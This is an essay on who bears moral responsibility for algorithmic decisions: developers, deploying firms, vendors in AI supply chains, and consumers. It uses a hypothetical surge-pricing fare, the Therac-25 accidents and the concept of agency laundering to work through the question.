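# Who is morally responsible for an algorithm's decision: developers, firms, technologies and consumers

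## What it means to be responsible for an algorithm's decision

Algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that computers carry out, now make many decisions that clerks and managers used to make, such as whether a bank lends, how risky a defendant looks, and what a flat or a taxi ride costs. A party is morally responsible for such a decision if its relation to the outcome makes it appropriate to praise it, blame it or demand an answer from it. People dispute who is responsible because several parties contribute to the result. A developer designs and builds the algorithm, a deployer, which may be the same company, uses it on customers, and the customers accept its output. On some accounts, the technology itself also plays a part.

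Pricing is a useful case because it is so ordinary. *Algorithmic Pricing* (Spann, Bertini and colleagues, 2024) defines the practice as "the use of programs to automate the setting of prices". It collects findings that about a third of the sellers of Amazon's best-selling products probably priced this way by 2016, and that at least a quarter of the buildings in a study of rent-setting software did by 2019. Software produces each price, but a firm chooses the objectives and limits, and much of the argument about responsibility depends on that division of labour.

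### A $48 fare

In a hypothetical case, a ride-hailing app multiplies a $20 fare by 2.4 during an emergency, and a rider accepts the $48 fare. The platform keeps 25 per cent, so it collects $12 instead of $5, and the driver gets $36 instead of $15.

An algorithm, not an employee, set the fare at 48. Engineers wrote the multiplier, which rises when riders outnumber free drivers. Managers chose its objective and put no cap on the multiplier. The app showed the rider one price and an "accept" button, which the rider tapped, and the driver took the trip.

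The missing cap counts as something the managers did, because a cap is feasible. According to Uber's *Surge pricing*, the company's team limits surges in an area during, for example, major emergencies that affect public safety. Whether the $48 fare is wrong at all is a separate question. Uber defends surge pricing on the grounds that without it, riders would wait longer or get no ride whenever demand exceeds the supply of drivers. Spann and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2015 UberX, which uses surge pricing, gave American riders $6.8 billion in consumer surplus, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay. A national total for a year is weak evidence about one fare in an emergency. But if the higher price brought out a driver who would otherwise have stayed at home, somebody may deserve credit for it, and the question of who is responsible applies to credit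 as well as blame.

### Senses of "responsible"

Two people can agree on every fact about the fare and still disagree about who is "responsible" for it, because they use the word differently. In the weakest sense, being responsible for an outcome means having helped to cause it. The engineers, managers, driver and rider all helped to cause the fare, as did the emergency.

Blameworthiness requires fault as well as causation, according to Joel Feinberg's analysis. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) recounts how this analysis was adopted by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who warned in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability. The driver helped cause the $48 charge but was arguably not at fault for driving someone home at the posted rate. Managers who knew that emergencies happen and left the multiplier uncapped are more likely to be blameworthy,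 provided that the charge was wrong.

Accountability is an obligation to explain and justify a decision to others. The political scientist Mark Bovens describes it as a relation between an actor and a forum, where the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose sanctions. If the city council summons the platform's regional director, she is accountable even if she has never seen the code. Cooper and colleagues note that people can be accountable because of their rank, their ability to explain or their ability to pay. They think blame is almost always sufficient for accountability, but not necessary. Accountability also requires somebody who can listen, which is a problem when decisions are automated. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) points out that a computer can process only the kinds of data it is equipped to receive. A rider trying to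 reach a hospital may find no field in the app in which to say so.

Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished, and it can exist without moral fault. If a court ordered a refund of the extra $28, the company would owe the money even if no employee had behaved badly.

All of these look back at something that has happened. Suppose a new head of pricing starts work the next morning. She caused nothing and deserves no blame for the night before, but she has a duty to decide what the app will charge in the next emergency. This is forward-looking responsibility, a duty to ensure that something does or doesn't happen. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, by the philosophers Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, adds a second forward-looking sense, responsibility as a virtue, which is the readiness to take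 on such duties voluntarily and with judgement.

Finding one party responsible does not by itself clear the others. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* gives the example of two independent assassins who both shoot a mayor, where either bullet would have killed her. Each assassin is fully responsible. The paper adds that people often reason as if responsibility were a fixed quantity, and assign less of it to one party once they have identified another responsible party.

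### Three conditions, and what software does to them

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most philosophical accounts share at least three conditions for holding someone morally responsible. The person must have helped cause the outcome and had some control over it. She must have been able to know and consider the likely consequences. She must also have been free to act otherwise.

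Software puts time and distance between designers' choices and their effects. The designers of an automated system determine in advance how it will decide, sometimes years before it affects people they rarely see. An engineer who wrote the multiplier with busy Friday nights in mind contributed to the $48 fare, but she had little control over that particular charge.

The knowledge condition is harder to meet when users see only a small part of what a program does. The encyclopedia's example is the risk scores that judges in several American states consulted in sentencing and parole decisions. An investigation showed that the judges did not fully understand how the scores were produced, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. In the surge case, the engineers know the formula and the rider knows about the emergency, but neither knows both. How much the rider knows depends partly on the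 app's design. *Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing* describes an older version of Uber's app that showed riders the multiplier and required them to acknowledge the higher price before their request went out to drivers. The invented app shows only "$48", so a rider who does not know the usual fare cannot tell that she is paying 2.4 times as much.

However, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that ignorance is an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible for a mistake she did not foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. By this standard, a pricing manager did not have to predict this emergency, only that emergencies would happen. Philosophers still dispute whether responsibility for a consequence requires having foreseen it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic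 Conditions of Moral Responsibility* treats this debate separately from the debate over control.

As for freedom, automation tends to move discretion upwards. When governments automated decisions on benefits, student loans and speeding fines, the official at the counter lost the power to make exceptions, and the managers and computer experts who turned policy into code gained it. The driver in the example is in the same position as that official. He can take the trip at $48 or decline it, but he cannot offer it at $20. The rider can pay or, as Uber's *How surge works* suggests, wait a few minutes to see if rates fall, though that may be poor advice in an emergency. Thompson remarks that officials who plead that they "had no choice" usually mean that they did not choose the range of options, and this seems right for both driver and rider. They remain responsible for what they did within that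 range, and any praise or blame has to specify which alternatives were realistically open to them.

How much control a person needs may also depend on which sense of responsibility is at issue, a question van de Poel and Sand raise. The new head of pricing had no control over last night's fare, but her forward-looking duty requires control only over the next one.

### The problem of many hands

Even when somebody meets all three conditions, that person can be hard to identify. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about government, where many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, so it is difficult to attribute the result to any of them. Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing, where companies divide the work among teams, build on other people's software, connect one system to another and run it all on hardware that can also fail.

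The classic illustration is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine for cancer made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs its history from lawsuits and regulators' files. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of the machines, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Three of them eventually died.

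The best-documented accidents happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. On 21 March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then moved the cursor up and corrected it. She had made this correction many times and did it quickly. The software had already registered the entry as complete, so one routine kept the settings for the old mode while another used the corrected one, and no check compared the two. The console displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's documentation did not explain, and a dose far below the one she had requested. Earlier stops like this had only caused delays, so she pressed the key to proceed. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the audio monitor was broken, so she could not know that the patient had felt a burning shock and was getting off the table when the beam came on again. Later simulations estimated that he received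 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180, and he died five months after the accident.

A single programmer wrote the Therac-25's software, and most of the other "many hands" in the case did not work on the code. AECL had decided not to keep all the independent hardware safeguards of its previous model, the Therac-20, which contained the same error but only blew fuses. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. Leveson and Turner report that after the first Tyler accident, the hospital's physicist asked whether there had been other overexposures. By his account, AECL's staff said they knew of none, although the company knew of an earlier accident in Hamilton, Ontario. The centre put the machine back into service on 7 April, and four days later it gave a second patient a fatal overdose. The physicist and the operator worked out together only after this second accident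 that fast typing triggered the fault.

Leveson and Turner warn against blaming accidents like the Therac-25 overdoses only on a software error, since fixing one bug leaves the conditions for the next. Their advice is about preventing accidents and doesn't imply that nobody was at fault. In the weaker version of the problem of assigning responsibility within a group, responsible individuals exist but are hard to identify. Van de Poel and his colleagues define a stronger version, in which one can reasonably hold the group responsible, but none of its members. The Therac-25 record mostly supports the weaker version. Someone decided to rely on software instead of hardware interlocks, and someone assured a worried hospital that an overdose was impossible.

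Thompson thinks responsibility can be traced to individuals much further than organisations usually trace it. He rejects the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because it would clear everyone involved and leave no one responsible. He also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. No one set "the cost of getting home that night", but two or three people probably created "a multiplier without a cap". He concedes that after a large disaster, the individuals' combined faults can still look small beside the harm. To deal with what is left over, he proposes giving named people, with enough independence and knowledge, the job of monitoring and correcting the organisation's structure, so that someone can be held to account next time.

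The analogy with pricing is imperfect in one respect, because the Therac-25 malfunctioned while the surge algorithm did what its makers built it to do. Investigators of the Therac-25 had to trace a timing error in old code. With the surge algorithm, they would look for the objective its makers gave it and what they left out, which are easier to find.

### Kinds of algorithmic pricing

What the people involved could know or control depends largely on the kind of pricing. Spann and colleagues divide every such system into input data, rules that transform the data, and an output, the price. In rule-based pricing, people write the rules, such as multiplying the fare by a set amount when waiting riders outnumber free cars by a given number. An engineer can read such a rule and work out beforehand what it will do in a crisis. In pricing that learns, people specify an objective, such as revenue,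 and a method, and the software adjusts its own rule using past results. A learning system might arrive at a multiplier of 2.4 from earlier disruptions although nobody had written a rule for emergencies. Learning systems also involve more people, since, as Cooper and colleagues describe, different teams choose the data, the model and the measure of success, and often start from components that another company trained. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that systems whose behaviour people can no longer control open a "responsibility gap", in which it seems someone should be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions for being responsible.

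Pricing systems also differ in what makes the price vary. Dynamic pricing changes over time with supply and demand, though a happy hour that the bar announces in advance does not count, while personalised pricing charges buyers different prices based on data about them. A system can do both or neither. The $48 fare is rule-based and dynamic but not personalised, because anyone requesting the same trip at that minute would have seen the same fare. Had the app quoted this rider $48 and her neighbour $35 because her past trips suggested she would pay more, somebody would also be responsible for using her history against her.

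### Who might be responsible for the $48

Some hold the developers responsible because they built priorities and limits into the code before any rider opened the app. Others hold the firm responsible because it chose to use the algorithm, could have overridden it and took the extra $7. Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher of technology, holds that technologies help shape what people perceive and do, so moral agency belongs to people and things in combination. His opponents regard even an elaborate algorithm as a tool and hold only people responsible. Some argue that consumers are partly responsible when they accept an algorithm's terms. Others, following Matthias, think that no one is responsible for certain decisions.

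## The case for holding developers responsible

The engineers who wrote the surge multiplier finished their work before the emergency, never met the rider and were not involved when the app quoted $48. In *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms*, the business ethics scholar Kirsten Martin (2018) denies that this distance excuses them. She argues that companies still have responsibilities for the algorithms they develop once those algorithms are in use, and that some designs make the developer accountable for the results.

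### Martin's argument

Her first premise is that algorithms are not neutral. They have moral consequences, and they can support or undercut ethical principles and strengthen or weaken people's rights. The surge formula gives the next free car to someone willing to pay 2.4 times the usual fare. A queue would give it to whoever asked first, and a human dispatcher might send it to whoever needed to get to a hospital. An engineer who picks the formula has picked one of these principles over the others, even if she thinks she is only balancing the number of riders and drivers.

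The second premise is that design determines which tasks people do and which software does, an idea that Verbeek takes much further. When software takes over a task, the duties that came with it still have to be assigned. In the surge case, the design gave nobody the job of reviewing an unusual fare before it reached a rider, and it left the driver no way to charge less.

Martin gives several grounds for holding the developer responsible for that division of labour. First, the developer knows the design choices, which are hard to undo once customers are using the product. If the programmers make no provision for mistakes, nobody further along can. She compares the developer's obligation to a doctor's obligation to give aid. Second, a company that sells software to courts or employers has chosen to take part in their decisions, and so takes on a duty to learn and respect the norms of that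 setting. She adds that value judgements are part of an engineer's job, as the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that they are part of a scientist's.

From these premises she concludes that if a design prevents people from taking responsibility for a decision, its designer should be accountable for the ethical consequences when the software is used. If the design lets people see what the software is doing and overrule it, much of the responsibility passes to them, though the developer remains accountable for the values in the formula.

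Much depends, then, on what counts as shutting people out. Martin assumes that every way of making decisions produces mistakes, so someone must be able to notice a mistake, judge whether it matters and correct it. She recounts how the Red Cross treated a software match as final and turned Catherine Taylor down for a job, although the software had attached another person's damaging record to her name. The same false match counted against her when she applied for federal housing, but an official there doubted it and checked.

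### Making an algorithm inscrutable

Martin also claims that by building an inscrutable algorithm, a company may voluntarily take on accountability for its part in the decision. On her view, the opacity counts against developers because it stopped everyone else from catching the error, but developers sometimes say they can't answer for a complex system's output because nobody can explain why the system produced it.

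"Voluntarily" is perhaps too strong, since few companies that keep a formula secret intend to accept responsibility by doing so. The claim is more convincing if it means that a developer that has made it impossible for the platform's managers to check a fare can't later blame them for not checking.

A more serious objection is that opacity, unlike secrecy, isn't always a choice, because a learning system accurate enough to be useful may be too complex for anyone to follow. Martin thinks justified cases of opacity are rare and points out that even then a company chooses where to sell its system. A company unwilling to explain its risk scores should not sell them to courts, where defendants are entitled to contest the evidence. Complexity is also a poor excuse for the missing cap on prices, since a developer can limit a multiplier to 1.5 without understanding how the system arrived at 2.4.

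A developer might also try to evade responsibility under this account by adding an "approve" button, giving a clerk three seconds to press it, and announcing that a human made the decision. Martin's test blocks this if applied strictly, because the clerk must really be able to recognise a bad price and change it. The rider's "accept" button fails the test for the same reason, since it lets her refuse the fare but not correct it.

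### Avoiding blame and having regard for consequences

The computer scientist Donald Gotterbarn (2001) made a related case in *Informatics and Professional Responsibility*, well before machine learning became common in business. He argued that decent programmers readily disclaim responsibility for what their programs do because of two misconceptions.

The first is that programming is ethically neutral, like solving a crossword. Gotterbarn tells of a programmer assigned to write software that moved a heavy X-ray device up and down a pole to fixed positions. The program did this accurately. One day a technician told a patient to get off the table and then sent the device to table-top height, but the patient had not heard, and the machine crushed him to death. Gotterbarn suggests that the programmer might have required an extra confirmation for that position if he had thought about the people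 around the pole. In another story, a contractor built a shoulder-held missile launcher that exceeded the required 97 per cent success rate against helicopters, but it sometimes overheated and burned the person firing it to death. When the government withheld the final payment, the company sued, arguing that it had met the specification in full. Gotterbarn calls both cases real but cites no source for either, so they are better as illustrations than as evidence of how programmers usually behave.

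The second misconception is that responsibility means legal blame, which attaches to whoever was most closely connected to the harm. People who think this way look for one culprit and excuse the rest, or spread the blame so widely that nobody bears much of it. Gotterbarn's example is an accounting system whose screens did not match the paper forms that clerks had to copy from. The designer of the screens could say that fetching the forms was not her job. Her boss and the client's manager had also failed to consult the clerks. Gotterbarn finds it absurd that the failures of several people should serve as a defence for each of them.

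Gotterbarn counters this with a distinction from the philosopher John Ladd. Negative responsibility concerns what exempts a person from blame or liability. Positive responsibility is an obligation to consider the consequences of one's actions for other people. A person can have it without directly causing harm, and several people can have it in different degrees. In the accounting case, he assigns more of it to the boss than to the designer, because the boss knew that the client's manager did not understand the clerks' daily work.

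Martin explains when developers must answer for an outcome, but leaves open what they must do beforehand. Ladd's concept of positive responsibility gives them a duty to act in advance, whether or not anyone will ever trace a harm back to them.

### What the surge engineers should have asked

The multiplier in the example depends only on the number of waiting riders and the number of free drivers. A flood can produce the same numbers as the end of a football match, and the app will then charge the same fare. If the engineers had considered the consequences, they would have asked how the platform would detect that the crowd was fleeing danger, and who could lower the fares at two in the morning.

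They should also have asked which mistake would be worse. Martin observes that the answer depends on the setting. Doctors would rather raise a false alarm than miss a cancer, while criminal courts would rather free a guilty person than convict an innocent one. If an emergency cap comes on during an ordinary busy night, fewer drivers turn out and riders wait longer, but if it stays off during a flood, people pay 2.4 times the usual fare to get away.

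Even a cap that comes on at the right time lowers drivers' pay. At a limit of 1.5, the rider would have paid $30 and the driver would have received $22.50 instead of $36. Some drivers who would have gone out for $36 might have stayed at home. Engineers have no special authority to choose between cheaper rides and more rides, so that looks like a decision for the managers. The engineers' duty was to make sure the managers knew they had this decision to make. If the engineers raised it and the managers chose to have no limit, the missing cap is mainly the managers' doing. But if the engineers never raised it, they made the decision themselves by leaving the limit out.

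### The limits of designers' foresight

Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, accept that designers bear part of the responsibility but doubt that they can bear as much as critics expect. Their running example is a delivery route. A planner working by hand will not find the shortest route, and the slack gives the driver room to adapt. An algorithm told to minimise distance removes that slack, which makes the driver's day harder although nobody intended it. Designers seldom consider the driver's preferences, such as where to stop for lunch, when they define a good route.

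Some of this is carelessness that better consultation would fix, but Bellenguez and colleagues think part of the limit is permanent. Designers write rules in advance for the general case. The people who use the tool learn from experience which cases are unusual and what has gone wrong before, and much of that knowledge can't be written as rules. Dividing the work therefore leaves some problems that each side assumes the other is handling.

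This is a good reason not to expect engineers to foresee every emergency, but a weaker reason to excuse the design of the surge system. A designer who knows that her rule will apply to cases she can't imagine has reason to let a person intervene, as Martin asks. Experienced users can catch the odd case only if the design still includes them, and the $48 fare went from the formula to the rider with no such person in between.

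Responsibility is harder to assign when software is used outside its intended setting. Suppose a company that drives patients to dialysis appointments licenses the multiplier, and its patients start paying surge fares on icy mornings. If the developer sold the software for that purpose, Martin's membership argument applies fully, and the developer should have found out that these passengers can't wait for the price to fall. If the company adapted the code without telling anyone, the membership argument doesn't apply, since the developer never chose to enter that setting. The argument from position still applies in part. The developer knows the formula assumes that riders can put off a trip, and it has a duty to state that assumption clearly for anyone who might reuse the code. Once it learns of the dialysis patients, its duty is greater because it can no longer plead ignorance.

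An emergency does not count as an unintended setting for a taxi app. People take taxis in emergencies, as patients lie on X-ray tables.

### The engineer or the employer

Martin's article is mostly about firms. Martin, Shilton and Smith (2019), in *Business and the Ethical Implications of Technology*, justify that emphasis on two grounds. Outside oversight of digital technology was still undeveloped, so restraint had to come from inside companies, and companies largely control engineers' design choices. The first reason is somewhat weaker now that the European Union has passed its AI Act, but the second still holds. For example, an engineer on the surge team may have wanted a cap but lacked the authority to add one.

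An engineer may still bear some responsibility when her employer ignores the ethics of design. Martin and colleagues point out that engineers in that position go on making moral decisions, only without having analysed them. Gotterbarn thinks computing professionals have a wider duty than plumbers do. A plumber must make sure that his work injures nobody, but need not advise customers on how new pipes will affect their business or quality of life. Gotterbarn thinks computing professionals owe that wider care to users and the public as well as to clients and employers. In the accounting case, he even says that the professional should go to the client's senior management and argue for reinstating the system they had dropped.

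Critics have replied that positive responsibility is hard to apply, that people disagree about what society needs and nobody has the authority to impose an answer, and that the idea confuses good engineering with good morals. Gotterbarn responded to such criticism in *Once More Unto the Breach* (2008), and he has rejected inflated readings of the duty. The criticism has some force against the demand to lobby a client's management, but much less against the modest duty in the surge case, because a developer can ask what the formula does in a flood without a theory of social needs.

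Individual engineers also have limited power. Widder and Nafus (2023), reviewed in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), showed that guidelines for responsible AI often assume a central control that engineers in these chains do not have. The law also gives engineers little professional standing to appeal to when they object. Tobey, in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, reported that American courts had almost universally declined to hold engineers to the standards that apply to doctors and lawyers. It seems reasonable, then, to expect the individual to notice the problem and report it, and to expect the employer to provide someone who will listen and can act. An engineer who warned her managers in writing has done most of what she could, and her employer has less excuse than before the warning.

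### When the developer is a supplier

So far the platform has employed its own engineers. Suppose instead that it licensed the multiplier from a vendor that sells the same software to taxi companies in fifty cities. The software's setting for the maximum multiplier is blank by default.

The vendor will say that the customer could have filled in the blank fare limit. The customer does bear the larger share of responsibility if the manual explained that a blank field means no limit and managers could change the value within minutes. But if the vendor kept the formula secret and delivered only finished fares, the larger share stays with the vendor. In either case, the vendor is responsible for leaving the default blank, because it could expect some customers not to change it. The vendor may also be better placed than any one customer to know the danger, because it has seen how the formula behaves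 during floods and transport strikes in other cities.

Vendors often use licence terms to disclaim liability. In 1996 Nissenbaum called this "ownership without liability" and listed it among the barriers to accountability, and Cooper and colleagues find the barrier still in place. A disclaimer may decide who pays in court, but it does not remove developers' moral responsibility for the default they wrote.

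General-purpose AI models can divide development among several companies. Most AI systems are no longer built wholly in-house, according to *AI Supply Chains* (2025). Suppose the vendor's next product uses a large language model to recommend multipliers from weather reports, news and traffic data. One company trained the model. The vendor then trained it further on past fares, which makes the vendor what *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) calls a "downstream developer". Finally, the platform added instructions for its own city. Martin's grounds for responsibility now apply to different companies. The vendor chose to enter the business of pricing rides, while the model's maker sold a tool for almost any purpose and may not know that it is used to set fares. Yet only the maker knows how it trained the model and where the model tends to fail.

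*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the same mismatch in general terms. No single party controls the whole chain from developer to user. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than the model's developer, but they customise the model in the settings where harm occurs. Users know best what they will use the system for, but may not know about faults that someone further up the chain has found.

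No party can see the whole chain either. Cobbe and colleagues (2023) use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see beyond its own contractual partners. *Position is Power* (2025) gives an example involving system prompts, the standing instructions that an organisation gives a language model before any user's request arrives. Each company in a chain can add its own, often without the others knowing. If the model then begins to treat some demographic group worse, a company can't tell whether the cause is its own prompt, an earlier one or the combination. In the surge case, the vendor's prompt might be "maximise revenue" and the platform's "respond quickly to shortages". Neither mentions emergencies, and together they might produce the 2.4 multiplier.

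When a chain of parties contributes to an algorithm's decision, we can assign responsibility by asking what each party was able to do. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) assigns a task to model makers if they have the information or capability to act constructively on it, could develop that capability, or have substantially greater means than others in the chain. It applies the same test to the companies downstream. Without the clause about developing a capability, a vendor could escape a duty by never learning to test its product.

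Under this test, the model's maker owes the vendor an honest account of the model's known failures. The vendor should test the product on simulated floods and cap what the model can recommend, which it can do without understanding how the model works. The platform, which knows its city, should set the cap at a sensible level and ask the vendor for any missing information. These duties overlap, and more than one company may fail in them at once. This is inconvenient for anyone who wants a single defendant, but, as Gotterbarn saw, it is no objection to holding each of them responsible.

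The EU's AI Act treats a company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system as its provider, with a provider's obligations. Similar reasoning applies to moral responsibility, since a vendor that retrains a model to set fares has made something new and can't treat it as the original developer's work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which describes the rule, adds that recording a downstream company as a system's owner does not by itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control.

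The limit matters most when the maker changes the model after selling it. Gotterbarn mentions a large American telephone outage in 1991 that followed a change to three lines in a program of several million. Nobody had tested the change, because it looked insignificant. An update to a widely used AI model can likewise disrupt many products that other companies have built on it. If such an update makes fares in fifty cities jump overnight, the maker should have given notice, since only the maker knew the change was coming. The vendor has an excuse for the first night, but by the second it should have reverted to the old version or capped the fares.

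## The case for holding the firm that uses the algorithm responsible

The platform decides what riders in its city pay, even if the vendor builds a cap into the software. It chooses the product, fills in the settings and sends the fares to its customers. The case for holding it responsible rests on this control, on the money it earns from the fares, and on its ability to use an algorithm to avoid explaining its decisions.

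### Choosing algorithms instead of prices

A shopkeeper who doubles the price of bottled water during a flood has chosen that price, but the managers of the ride-hailing platform may not have known about the $48 fare when the app quoted it. *Value creation in an algorithmic world* (Nunan and Di Domenico, 2022) describes a general shift in which managers go from selecting prices to selecting the algorithms that generate them. Firms have long charged different customers different prices, but they could change prices only so fast and so often, and managers decided on each change. Software removes those limits, and as it becomes more advanced, managers are less directly involved in setting each price.

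Managers remain responsible despite this distance, because whoever approves a pricing algorithm makes a decision about thousands of prices at once. The manager who left the surge multiplier uncapped did not set this rider's fare at $48, but she did decide that any rider might pay 2.4 times the usual fare, or five times. The algorithm gave her less control over single fares but more over the overall pattern of fares, and leaving out the cap was a decision about that pattern.

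Nunan and Di Domenico mention a textbook about flies that was once listed on Amazon for more than $23 million because imperfect pricing algorithms were competing with each other. Probably no seller wanted that price. But a seller could have set a ceiling of, say, $500 without predicting what a rival's software would do.

The platform also keeps its control after launch. Its managers can switch the multiplier off or limit it during a flood, as Uber says its team does in major emergencies. An engineer who has moved to another company can do neither. This makes the platform more responsible than the developer for harms that appear during use, although on Martin's account the developer still answers for a design that shuts people out. Nunan and Di Domenico warn that a firm's employees may not understand what its pricing does to customers, and they recommend manual adjustments where the results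 are unfair. If a platform chooses to have nobody on duty who understands the multiplier, it can't use the resulting loss of control as an excuse.

### The extra $7

Gaining from a harm does not by itself add blame. The surge raised the platform's commission from $5 to $12, but it raised the driver's share of the fare by $21. If profit alone made a party blameworthy, the driver would be more to blame than the platform. And if the platform charged a flat $5 per trip, its managers would gain nothing from the higher fare, but leaving the multiplier uncapped would be just as careless.

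Profit can add blame indirectly, through motive. Managers who rejected an emergency cap because emergencies are profitable acted on a worse reason than managers who rejected it because they feared that drivers would stay at home. Profit also affects how much care we can expect. A firm whose income rises with the multiplier has good reason to track it, and can afford to pay someone to find out why it is so high.

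The duty to repair doesn't depend on motive. Suppose the correct fare was $20, but a fault that no reasonable test would have found counted every waiting rider twice. Nobody at the platform is to blame, but once the managers learn of the fault, they have no good reason to keep the platform's $7 share of the overcharge. Returning it still leaves the rider $21 short, because the rest went to the driver, who earned it in good faith. Making the platform pay the full $28 requires the further principle that a firm running a system for its own benefit should bear the losses the system causes others.

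In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) considers strict liability for AI systems, under which owners or operators pay for the harm a system does even if nobody can show that they were at fault. List thinks this might encourage safer systems and would probably lead firms to insure themselves. He also quotes a referee's suggestion that deployers could be held responsible when an AI system acts unreasonably in pursuit of their purposes, as employers are for their staff.

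The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, discussing Feinberg's work, notes that making one party liable for another's wrongdoing conflicts with the ideal that people answer only for their own voluntary faults. A refund mostly avoids this conflict because it doesn't have to condemn anyone. If the $48 fare was fair, the platform's profit gives the rider no claim.

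### Agency laundering

A rider who complains about a fare may be told that the algorithm set it. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, treat some replies like this as wrong in themselves, apart from any wrong in the decision. A party launders its agency when it obscures its own responsibility by having a technology or process act, and lets this block other people's demands that it account for what was done. The name comes from money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with a legitimate business's takings.

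Their definition has five conditions, and all of them must hold:

1. The party is morally responsible with respect to some domain.
2. It ensures that something else (a process, a person or an organisation) has some causal responsibility in that domain.
3. It ascribes morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability, to what this other thing does, either openly or by implication.
4. By doing so, it obscures how far its own conduct caused the results.
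5. Because of this, it fails to account adequately for events in the domain for which it is morally responsible.

On their view, a party is morally responsible for an event only if it had a duty in the matter and also meets the usual conditions of causation and capacity.

They illustrate the definition with a university department. The chair wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do it alone, but she would rather not face the colleagues who teach it. She appoints a committee of people she knows agree with her, and when the colleagues protest, she replies that the committee decided. A second chair also wants the subject gone and knows that any committee would vote against it, but appoints one because she believes in democratic government of the department. The first four conditions plausibly hold for her too, but she only has to explain why she formed a committee, and she can do that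 truthfully. Her case is ordinary delegation, while the first chair has hidden that she arranged the result.

Rubel and colleagues then compare two ways Uber's app kept drivers working. In the first, the app might remind a driver that she was close to her goal of $50 for the shift, or offer her the next trip before she had finished the current one. In the second, it told drivers when Uber expected surge pricing, for example on New Year's Eve. Both practices meet the first three conditions, because Uber had responsibilities in getting drivers onto the road, used software that helped to get them there, and presented the software's messages as reliable.

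The reminders and queued trips don't meet the last two conditions. They may exploit drivers' psychology, but Uber did not hide that it was using them to keep people driving, and a spokesperson described them to the *New York Times* as incentives. Rubel and colleagues accept that their verdict might change if the app became so compulsive that drivers were no longer really choosing to keep working.

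The surge forecasts are different because they influenced what they predicted. A driver might go to Times Square expecting high fares, find that the surge had disappeared because so many others had done the same, and carry passengers at the normal rate. Uber had created the difference in pay, defined what counted as a surge and used the prospect of one to attract drivers. Yet Travis Kalanick, its co-founder and former chief executive, said of surge pricing, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." According to Rubel and colleagues, this obscured Uber's part in the outcome and gave disappointed drivers an inadequate explanation, so the fourth and fifth conditions hold as well.

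Uber's responsibility depends largely on how it described the forecast. If the app had warned drivers that the surge would shrink as more of them arrived, Uber would probably not have been hiding anything, even if some drivers were still disappointed.

The case is about drivers' pay, but the same test applies to the rider's $48 fare. If the platform tells her that the algorithm simply reflects demand, it passes off a formula its managers chose as a neutral measurement and leaves out that the fare has no cap. It would not be laundering its part in the fare if it told her that the managers decided against a cap because they feared a shortage of drivers, though she may still think the fare unjust. A platform could also launder its part in a fare that is fair, since the wrong lies in blocking the demand that it account for its decision.

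Someone who launders agency meets the conditions for being responsible and conceals it, whereas in a responsibility gap nobody meets them. One of Matthias's examples of a gap is an AI toy that injures a child while learning its way around a new home. Rubel and colleagues look at what the manufacturer did earlier. If it sold the toy without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler, it must answer for that decision, and it would be laundering its agency if it replied that nobody can predict a learning machine. They do not deny that real gaps may exist. They also leave open whether a party can launder its agency by accident, as a manager might if she sincerely believed that the market had set the fare. The rider would still get no proper account, but the manager would be closer to careless than deceitful.

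### Can a firm be responsible, or only its members?

Saying that the platform left out a cap may be shorthand for saying that certain managers did. List, who developed a theory of group agency with the philosopher Philip Pettit, thinks such statements are often more than shorthand. He defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on both. Social scientists explain what firms and states do by attributing beliefs and goals to them, and a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' model of a rational agent better than any human does. List argues that if we can't explain an organisation's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have provisional grounds for believing that it is one, just as we have for believing in electromagnetic fields. The pedestrians on a street are not a group agent, because treating them as one explains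 nothing.

Responsibility requires more than agency of this kind, since animals have goals too. List adds that the agent must be able to judge its options as right or wrong and act on that judgement, and must meet the usual conditions of knowledge and control. He thinks well-organised companies can meet these conditions. Many have ethics committees and compliance departments, and a company can give a reasoned reply to a critic's moral argument.

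Pettit uses the *Herald of Free Enterprise* to show what we miss by looking only at individuals. The ferry sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster.

A group can even reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts. Suppose three managers agree to leave the multiplier uncapped only if high fares bring out drivers in an emergency, riders who can't pay have another way home, and the public will tolerate the fares. They vote on each claim separately, and each manager rejects a different one, so all three claims pass two to one and the committee leaves out the cap. Yet every manager, having rejected one claim, thinks there should be a cap. If the committee had also voted on the cap itself, it would have voted for one and contradicted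 the claims it had accepted. List cites formal results showing that a group may be able to stay rational only if its view on each question does not simply follow its members' views on that question.

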